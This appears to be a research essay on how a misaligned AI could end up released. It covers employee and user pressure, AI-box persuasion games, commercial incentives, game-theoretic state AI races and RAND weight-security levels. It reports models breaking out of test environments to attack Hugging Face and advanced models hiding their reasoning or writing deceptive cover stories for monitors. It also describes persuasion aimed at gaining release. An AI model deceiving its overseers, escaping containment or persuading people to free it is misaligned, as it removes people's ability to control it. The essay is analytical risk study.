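The public also received an unplanned warning when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice the attack for several days. Within about a week of the news, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to develop open-source AI for cyber defence, and many of them had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Advocates of AI safety drew nearly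 the opposite lesson. A larger disaster might produce more agreement, but the response to this one gives little support to the plan of releasing a misaligned AI to warn the public.

Worried employees are the people most likely to be tempted to release a misaligned AI, and some of them have access to its weights. But it would be much safer for them to publish the evidence of misalignment without the weights. Other well-meaning people would publish weights because they think the model is safe and the benefits are large. For instance, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (2026) presents open-weight models as a tool for activists against authoritarian governments.

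### Sympathy for the AI

Hendrycks and colleagues predicted in 2023 that people would grow attached to chatbots and that some would demand rights or autonomy for them. The best evidence so far comes from GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o. The most common reason people gave for keeping GPT-4o was trust and their relationship with it. In 11,613 of the posts, people asked OpenAI to restore or keep access to the model, and 976 posts asked for long-term preservation or independent use, a category that includes publishing the weights. In a press release, the #keep4o community demanded the text-only weights. Damore (2026), in *Open Source GPT-4o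 Petition*, counted 1,234 signatures for the same demand on the day after the model's retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users built their own imitations.

GPT-4o was far from capable of causing a catastrophe, though according to Wu a member of OpenAI's own staff called it "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. Its admirers had no copy of the model, but they got it back for six months by pressuring OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's conversational style. These reasons seem to reflect concern for customers rather than sympathy for the model, but similar pressure from devoted users could lead a company to bring back a dangerous model.

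In 2025, a man named James, who goes by his middle name in interviews, came to believe that ChatGPT was alive and tried to free it. According to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), he spent $900 on a computer to rescue it from OpenAI and kept the plan secret in case the company shut the chatbot down. He told CNN that he had wanted to "free the digital God from its prison" and that ChatGPT had helped instruct him on what to buy and where. He didn't have the model's weights, so he had no way to run ChatGPT on the computer. He gave up the idea after reading a newspaper article about another man with a similar delusion.

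OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, or about 560,000 people by NPR's calculation. Very few of them can have plans like James's, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people would free an AI. Sympathy is still probably the most widespread of these motives, but nearly everyone who feels it has no access to the weights. An employee who came to feel as James did might have that access. This could happen, since James had no history of psychosis and developers' staff spend a great deal of time with their models.

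### Persuasion by the AI

James's wish to free the AI grew out of his conversations with it. People had feared much earlier that an AI's keeper might come to want this. In 2002, Yudkowsky began testing that fear with a game in which one person plays the AI and another plays a gatekeeper who has decided in advance not to let it out. They talk by text for at least two hours. The AI's player may not offer real money or make real threats, and a release counts only if the gatekeeper makes it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but must keep talking.

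Yudkowsky won the first two games, for stakes of $10 and $20, against people who had doubted that any AI could persuade them. He played three more after people began offering thousands of dollars, winning one and losing two, according to his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* Others have since played with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is one player's account of giving in.

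The players agree never to reveal what they said. Yudkowsky argues that people who read a winning argument would insist it would not have worked on them. He may be right, but the secrecy also keeps anyone from learning whether the argument would work on a professional, or whether it depended on being in a game. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The rules also give a single gatekeeper sole authority and forbid consulting friends, which excludes an obvious precaution. Yudkowsky suggested trying a committee of gatekeepers but left that to others.

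Much better evidence on AI persuasion arrived in 2026, although it addresses a different question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders were elite competitive debaters who had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the debaters moved opinions by 8 points and the AI by about 13. In another experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

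The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, whereas the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

These participants differed from a trained gatekeeper in most of the ways that matter. They were strangers on the internet who did not know whether they were talking to a machine, had no duty to resist, and could lose at most £1. Shifting someone's view on a policy question by 13 points is far easier than getting them to break the main rule of their job. The effect also faded from 13 points to 2 when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later.

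The risk may be greater than these experiments suggest, because a gatekeeper might talk to the AI every day for years, and developers already have unreleased models much stronger than the ones tested. Hackenburg and colleagues trained people to persuade, not to resist persuasion, so their results do not show how much training would help a gatekeeper. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that people complied less over repeated interactions once the AI had shown itself to be unreliable. A misaligned AI that wanted to get out would therefore have good reason to be reliable until it did. Given the speed result, gatekeepers can at least restrict the AI to short, slow messages, though this would make it somewhat less useful.

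An AI may not need to argue for its release. If it gave a few trusted visitors a cure for a disease, a profitable investment and a proof of a famous theorem, those visitors would ask for more, and many other people would want the same. The keepers would then face pressure to release it from patients, customers and perhaps their own board, who would all have good evidence that the AI was useful.

### Commercial pressure

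Developers already have unreleased models that outsiders would pay a great deal to use. One of them, a research version of Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to do for more than 150 years. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios in November 2026, reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the companies could fix the problem, while others wanted them to stop training new models. Employees who understood what a release would mean feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

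OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

The employees were anonymous, and their fear about executives is a prediction. Mills also says that both companies were holding back models far more powerful than their public ones, which is evidence of restraint. But holding those models back keeps costing the companies revenue, and Anthropic now has public shareholders. Only a few executives at each company can approve a launch. They are the only group that certainly has the means to release a model, and earning money from models is part of their job.

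Even a well-meaning company could deliberately release a misaligned AI, through an ordinary launch, if it wrongly believed the model was safe. Companies have misjudged models before. Wu recounts that OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o in the ordinary way, then withdrew it in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI could undo the mistake because the model was on its own servers and did not try to prevent its withdrawal.

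A company could release a misaligned model even if everyone there were honest and careful, because more capable models may be easier to misjudge. Mills's sources said that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in ten is dangerously misaligned, and that a company's tests catch 80% of those and pass every safe one. About 2% of the models that pass are then misaligned, and a company that launches ten of them has a 20% chance of releasing at least one that is misaligned, assuming the cases are independent. If the models learn to recognise tests and the company catches only 20% of the misaligned ones, the chance over ten launches rises to 57%.

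## Would a state release an AI it might not control to gain an advantage?

Governments, unlike most companies, might release a powerful AI because they fear that a hostile government will use a similar one to dominate them. A state would probably release it by giving it so much freedom in weapons research, cyberattacks or running the economy that nobody could check most of what it did, not by publishing its weights. Whether leaders would do this with a misaligned AI depends largely on whether they think it is safe, suspect that it isn't, or know that it isn't.

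### What the leaders believe

Leaders who wrongly think the AI is safe would release it by mistake, as a company might, and in some ways they are more likely than a company to make that mistake. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work, would push states to develop it quickly and in secret, and would tempt them to move resources from controlling the AI to making it more capable. Fewer outsiders would be able to notice if a secret project's safety tests were poor.

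Leaders who suspect the AI is misaligned might gamble on it anyway. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan calls it "imperative" that America and its allies win the AI race, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite both as political support for racing, though they doubted at the time that a race to AGI had really begun. The statements are evidence that officials want to be first, but they don't show how much risk of catastrophe anyone in government would accept.

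A state might also release an AI that it knows is misaligned, as a weapon or a threat, like the army in Critch and Krueger's example of malice. This is less likely than a mistake or a gamble, because the AI may turn on the state that released it, and a state that wants to hurt an enemy already has missiles and software it can control. Such an AI would also make a poor threat. The state would have to convince its enemy that it would release something that might kill its own people, and nuclear weapons already provide that kind of threat, with better control over when and where the damage happens.

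A state would more plausibly release such an AI if it expected the damage to fall only on its enemy. In 2017, the NotPetya malware, which the American and British governments attribute to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia. Leaders could similarly release an AI they knew was harmful because they misjudged whom it would harm.

A government with no unusual aims could still release a misaligned AI. It wants an AI that follows its orders, and it may mistakenly believe it has one or gamble that it does.

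### A worked example

The payoffs in this example are invented, to illustrate how fear of a rival can change the decision. Suppose a state holds an AI that will prove catastrophic with probability q. Deploying it first is worth 1 to the state if all goes well and 0 if there is a catastrophe. If the state waits, a rival deploys an equally risky AI with probability r. Coming second is worth 0.3, or 0 if the rival's AI proves catastrophic. If neither deploys, the status quo is worth 0.8. Deploying is then worth 1 − q on average, while waiting is worth

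0.3r(1 − q) + 0.8(1 − r)

The state does better by deploying if

q < 1 − 0.8(1 − r)/(1 − 0.3r)

If the rival is certain not to deploy (r = 0), the state should deploy only if the risk of catastrophe is below 20%. The limit rises to 53% if the rival has a 50% chance of deploying, and to about 89% at r = 0.9. The reward for going first is the same in all three cases, so the limit rises only because the state fears that the rival will deploy. At r = 0.9, a state that thinks its AI has an 80% chance of destroying it should still deploy, because deploying is worth 0.2 on average and waiting is worth 0.13.

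If catastrophe is nearly certain, the state should deploy only if r, the chance that the rival will deploy, is close to 1. If q is 95%, r has to be above about 96%, and if q is 99%, r has to be above about 99%.

Leaders who wrongly think the AI is safe don't need pressure from a rival to deploy it. If they put q at 2%, they will deploy it whatever r is, even if q is actually 90%.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

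The rival is making the same calculation, so r depends partly on what the rival thinks the state will do. Suppose both face the payoffs in the example. If q is below 20%, each does better by deploying, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither deployed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If q is above 20%, each prefers to match the other's choice, so mutual restraint and mutual deployment are both stable. This is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. At q = 40%, each state should wait if it thinks the other is less than about 32% likely to deploy.

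A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, uses a similar model to work out where one game turns into the other. The boundary is the gain from winning divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a catastrophe. In the worked example, winning adds 0.2 to the status quo and a catastrophe subtracts 0.8, so the boundary is 20%. If a catastrophe were nine times as bad as winning is good, the boundary would be 10%. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the boundary, which depends only on what a state would do if its rival held back.

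The best-known model of this kind comes from RAND, the American research organisation where two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries that each develop AGI either at a normal pace or at an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for the added risk. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, where x is less than a half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

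(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the shared risk, c. If A is 1, B is 0.3 and x is 0.2, this gain is 0.21, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 0.21 and a trust dilemma if c is above it. The prisoner's dilemma in the title therefore assumes that the advantage of being first outweighs the shared risk. In both games, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should accelerate too, since it will face c either way.

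Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them develops AGI. Repetition often helps people cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating. But whoever gets AGI ends the game, so the threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer. If p is the chance that nobody develops AGI in a given round, C is what each country earns in that round when both keep to the normal pace, and F is what it would earn by accelerating alone, then countries that each commit to one pace will both choose the normal one if

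((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Suppose the second bracket equals 0.1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the normal pace has to yield only about 0.01 more per round than accelerating, but if the chance is 90%, it has to yield 0.9 more. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when the AI is nearly ready.

Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, two states that both hold back get 10 each, a state that races alone gets 2 while its rival gets 0, and two that race get 1 each. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because they take racing to be dangerous even for a state with no competitor, and their result depends on this. They defend it using a belief held by people who want to race, that superintelligence could overwhelm any military. If that is true, a superintelligence that escaped control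 could overwhelm the state that built it, rivals might go to war to prevent its completion, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government.

This is a good argument against starting a race, but it doesn't rule out a gamble by a state that already distrusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe an American government that thinks its superintelligence has a 10% chance of escaping control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America holds back. It regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, so it goes ahead. Not everyone ranks those outcomes equally. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, said it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind by igniting the atmosphere with an atomic bomb. Calculations showed that the risk was very small, and the government tested the bomb in July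 1945. The US had started the project because it feared a German bomb, but continued after Germany surrendered that May, partly because it was still at war with Japan.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a pause on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Each of two states either races or pauses. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the state wins, while pausing makes winning slower but safe. Winning safely is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −C. The model allows C to be larger than 1, which makes a pause possible because a state with much more to lose from a catastrophe than from defeat will give up some chance of winning.

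In a contest between two equally capable states where the loser gets nothing and the outcome is fairly predictable, a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' appendix imply that a mutual pause is stable in this case once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would pause while its rival raced only if a catastrophe were at least about 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. Between those figures, the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would pause only if it expected the other to pause too.

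The calculation changes when one state is ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both states make the same choice, it should pause, even if its rival keeps racing, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The trailing state should keep racing until a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion" because the trailing state takes advantage of the leader's caution.

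However, their model may overstate the appeal of pausing. In it, a state that pauses against an equal rival still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. Pausing would be less attractive if it guaranteed defeat, or if the safety work done during the pause failed.

All these models describe a race to build an AI. Building one takes years and involves data centres that a rival can watch, but releasing one that already exists could take an afternoon. Each state would have less warning of a release by the other, so it would have more reason to act on its fears.

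### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that two states will race even if both understand that the AI may well kill everyone. It calls this the "suicide region". It argues that only the winner gets the prize, everyone shares the risk of extinction, and a state that waits faces "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty". It concludes that the rational move is to ignore the risk.

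Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the argument mathematically. Let π be the chance that the AI is safe, V the value of winning, I the cost of deploying and D the damage from a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth

πV − (1 − π)D − I

and coming second is worth −(1 − π)D. The difference between them is πV − I, which does not contain D. The catastrophe cancels out because it hits both states equally, whoever deploys.

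For example, suppose the AI has a 50% chance of being safe and costs 1 to deploy. A state should go first if the prize is worth more than 2, however much damage a catastrophe would do. But if the damage is 100, deployment has a positive value only when the prize is worth more than 102, and if the damage is 1,000, only when the prize is worth more than 1,002. The suicide region lies between 2 and those figures, so a worse catastrophe makes it larger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related result for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

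Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to refrain. In Tan's AI race, refraining only lets the rival go first.

The result depends entirely on that assumption, which amounts to setting r to 1 in the worked example. Even small departures from 1 change the result a great deal. The table shows the highest risk of catastrophe at which a state should deploy, with a catastrophe valued at 0, −10 or −100. At 0, a catastrophe is four times as bad, relative to the status quo, as winning is good. At −10 it is 54 times as bad, and at −100 about 500 times.

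| Chance that the rival deploys if the state waits | Catastrophe worth 0 | Catastrophe worth −10 | Catastrophe worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 53% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 89% | 38% | 6% |
| 99% | 99% | 87% | 41% |
| 100% | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |

The size of the catastrophe matters in every row but the last. A state that is 90% sure its rival will deploy should still refuse to deploy an AI with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, if it thinks the catastrophe would be about 500 times as bad as winning would be good. Tan and the Lowy Institute are right that a shared disaster may not deter a state that regards its rival's move as inevitable. But few governments could be that certain of another's plans, and a little doubt restores much of the deterrent.

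If containment works, a state could also finish its AI, keep it contained, and release it only if a rival released one first. Tan's model leaves out this option. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a commentator who argues that making a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same action, so a state that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Containment would separate the two actions. Being able to retaliate would make waiting more attractive, provided the second AI could still affect the outcome after the first had a head start. It would also mean that one state's release led the other to release its AI too.

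Tan adds that a state has more reason to go first if it believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. The incentive grows by D multiplied by the difference the state sees between the two AIs' chances of being safe, which Tan calls the saviour premium. If D is 100 and the state thinks its AI is ten percentage points more likely to be safe, the premium is 10, five times the prize that was enough to justify going first in the earlier example. The states that most fear a catastrophe and most trust their own engineers would therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Both rivals could believe their own AI is safer, though at most one of them would be right.

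### How people and language models play the game

The models assume that leaders calculate well, and there is some experimental evidence on how people actually behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants, recruited online, from 172 pairs. The two participants in each pair played competing companies. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

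If both players chose safe development, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe development, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end also won 100 points, worth £2, or half that for a tie. But a winner who had made unsafe choices might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, for a player who had always chosen unsafe development, and proportionately lower for one who had chosen it less often.

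The table shows the average points earned by players who made the same choice in every round, calculated from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas. It also shows the share of people's actual choices from the second round onwards that were unsafe.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Both always safe | Always unsafe, against a safe rival | Both always unsafe | Always safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe choices people made |
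|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56% |

Two players who are always safe earn more than two who are always unsafe once the maximum risk exceeds 13.2%. This threshold follows from the payoffs and doesn't mark an observed change in behaviour. At maximum risks of 60% and 90%, players limited to these two strategies would face a trust dilemma, in which each does better by matching the other's strategy. People still made unsafe choices more than half the time. This was not always a mistake, because a single unsafe choice could win the race by half a step at little risk.

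Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction came true. In a later analysis, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it.

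The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safe development, players who were further behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings are exploratory and do not establish cause and effect.

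*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models played the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human figure of 56%, while three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%. People also varied far more than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two.

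It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked this in detail only for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The results are weak evidence of what a government would do, unless its leaders asked an AI for advice. The advice might then depend heavily on which company's model they used.

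The human experiment is not strong evidence about governments either. Participants played for a bonus of at most £5 in a session of about twenty minutes, with no advisers, spies or voters. More importantly, only the winner could suffer a setback, whereas a misaligned AI could harm the loser just as badly. The experiment did not test whether a shared risk makes people more cautious or, as Tan's model implies, gives them no reason to wait.

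The tendency to copy a rival is the finding most likely to apply to governments, because people also do this in many other repeated-game experiments. If governments do too, one reckless deployment would make others more likely. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that fell behind regularly went to war. Players in a war game at least act as states, though they too risk nothing real.

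### Would leaders risk a disaster they share?

An obvious objection is that a state gains nothing from a catastrophe that destroys it along with its enemies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and argue that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest. They accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and point out that a state can influence what its opponent does. They also doubt that the first state to build AGI could completely dominate the others. If coming second were worth 0.7 in the worked example instead of 0.3, the highest acceptable risk at r = 0.9 would fall from 89% to 78%. It would still be high because a state that fears its rival will deploy sees the status quo as unlikely to last.

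The reply works well for two governments that agree the AI is very dangerous and care about their countries' survival. Each would have good reason to hold back if it were fairly sure the other would, which is why inspections and talks between the United States and China could matter so much. But governments may disagree about the danger. Suppose one state puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% and its rival puts it at 10%. With the payoffs in the example, the optimistic state will deploy regardless of what it expects the other to do. The pessimistic state would prefer that neither deploy, but it should deploy first if it thinks its rival is more than 59% likely to deploy. An optimistic government can therefore lead a much more worried one to release its AI, even though both are acting rationally on their own estimates.

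Some regimes also have little to lose. For a government about to be defeated in a war or overthrown, the status quo might be worth 0.1 instead of 0.8. It should then deploy an AI with a risk of catastrophe as high as 90%, even if no rival has one. This assumes its leaders see a global catastrophe as only slightly worse than their own defeat. If they cared about everyone else too, and valued a catastrophe at −10, the limit would be about 8%. The danger comes from leaders who expect to be killed or imprisoned if they lose, and who can order a release without the consent of anyone with more to lose.

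Leaders may have other private motives. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that someone in power might see superintelligence as a chance to live almost forever instead of dying of old age. The post's author replies that few government leaders are thinking about this yet, though heads of AI companies may be. An elderly autocrat who did think about it might accept a risk that would make no sense for the country.

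Desperate regimes capable of building or stealing a leading AI should be rare. A more ordinary danger is that the people who decide on the release never learn how large the risk is. Officials may understate the risk when they report it to their superiors, especially if they know that the leader wants to deploy. Suppose engineers think the risk is 40%, and their director and then the minister each report only two-thirds of the figure they receive. The leader hears 18%, which is below the 20% risk that the state in the example should accept even without a rival.

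The space shuttle program is a well-known precedent for such a gap. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If a misaligned AI deceived its testers, even the engineers might report that it was safe, and a cautious leader would then have no reason to keep it contained.

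## How well can a dangerous model be guarded against thieves and insiders?

A company or government that decides to contain a misaligned AI also has to stop everyone else from copying its weights. Anyone who steals them would probably know less about the danger, and would avoid nearly all the cost of building the model. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4, whereas *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per 750 words.

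Small chances of theft add up just as small chances of release do. If five developers each held an equally dangerous model, and each had a 2% chance per year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft in ten years would be 64%.

### Attackers and security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways an attacker could reach a model's weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these against real targets. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting flaws in software or stealing passwords. Others go through the company's suppliers, buildings or staff, and include bribery, extortion and training an agent to apply for a job there. A defence against one kind of attack may do nothing against another, since even software with no flaws would not stop an engineer from taking a bribe.

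RAND then divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed by each route. Eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible only for the top two classes, which consist mainly of states. Each security level is the protection a developer needs against the matching class of attacker, and includes everything required at the levels below.

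| Level | What it should probably stop | Typical attackers | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers | Two-step login, records of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professional hackers, or skilled groups making little effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, tests by outside specialists |
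| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, no direct reading of the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state cares about most | A completely isolated network, or sealed hardware that cannot output the weights |

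Criminal gangs and the developer's own employees are in the same security level because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures differ. A developer at SL2 may therefore be fairly safe from outsiders but have little protection against its own staff.

The higher levels also require more independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing against a particular attack, and the failures were independent, two layers would let the attack through 1% of the time and four layers 0.01% of the time. Real layers are less independent, because the same supplier may have made several of them, or the same person may administer them.

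The levels are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed most about the top two. Some thought the measures for SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND said only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and in 2024 it said that nobody could yet build one.

### Where developers stand in 2026

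*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the security of the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. This is one author's assessment, not the result of an inspection. Some companies have gone further in some areas. By February 2026, Anthropic was letting only approved programs run on some of its systems, which is an SL4 measure. It was also limiting outgoing data, but through its network, whereas SL4 requires limits built into hardware. OpenAI may have taken similar steps but had published less about them.

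If the assessment is right, the leading developers could probably stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, but not an intelligence agency making an ordinary effort. A state that feared a rival was about to deploy a powerful AI would probably try much harder.

The essay's main concern is models that companies use only internally. These include versions without safeguards and "model organisms", which researchers train to deceive or cheat so that they can study the behaviour. Some may never get a full safety evaluation, because nobody intends to release them. The essay proposes that companies protect any internal model riskier than their best public one against at least RAND's fourth class of attacker. That seems sensible, since a thief might take a model organism without realising that its developers had made it misaligned on purpose.

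### Thefts, leaks and lapses

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts, no confirmed theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. None appears to have become public since.

However, by RAND's count, the weights of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, have leaked irreversibly. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody soon posted them online. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that approached GPT-4's performance, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so no one had to break in.

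The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. The owner may never notice that someone has copied a file. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

In April 2026, an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that this happened on the day Anthropic launched the model to a limited set of organisations. The group could use the model, but there is no report that they obtained its weights, so Anthropic could still shut them out. A group that reached a contained, misaligned model this way could use it until somebody noticed.

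Anthropic had two other lapses the month before. A misconfigured website system revealed information about Mythos Preview before the company meant to announce it, and the company accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither lapse exposed any weights, but both were basic mistakes, and a company that makes several within weeks may also make a more serious one.

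The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months after the warning, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. The German broadcaster DW reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released were among those involved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

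The warnings were mainly about the models' own behaviour, but the same executives also decide how much inconvenience to accept to keep thieves out. At SL4, RAND would give the security team a veto over product decisions, "formally and in practice", a power the two employees evidently did not have.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

A developer with untracked copies of a model on many machines can't be sure of guarding all of them. At SL3, the weights stay in a few central places, and researchers cannot make their own copies. RAND suggests letting at most 20 people copy the weights and at most 50 work with them directly, on an isolated network. Up to 100 more could run their own programs on the weights through a connection that returns very little data. No outside service would have access.

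Limiting how many people can copy the weights greatly reduces the risk from insiders. In the earlier example of five developers with a thousand employees each, a rate of one destructive person in ten thousand gave a 39% chance that at least one was on the staff. If only 20 people at each developer could copy the weights, the chance that at least one of those 100 people was destructive would be 1%. A foreign agency would also have fewer people to bribe or threaten, and a hacker would have fewer accounts to take over.

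Restricting access to a model's weights mainly hinders research. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Much of the software that researchers use to study a model's inner workings needs full access to the weights, which breaks RAND's rules for SL3. That research might reveal whether the model is misaligned, so a developer that protects the weights too strictly may learn less about the danger.

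The developer also has to decide whom to trust. RAND recommends background checks for all employees and a thorough screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. Colleagues can also help by noticing warning signs, though in a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in only just under 40% of cases.

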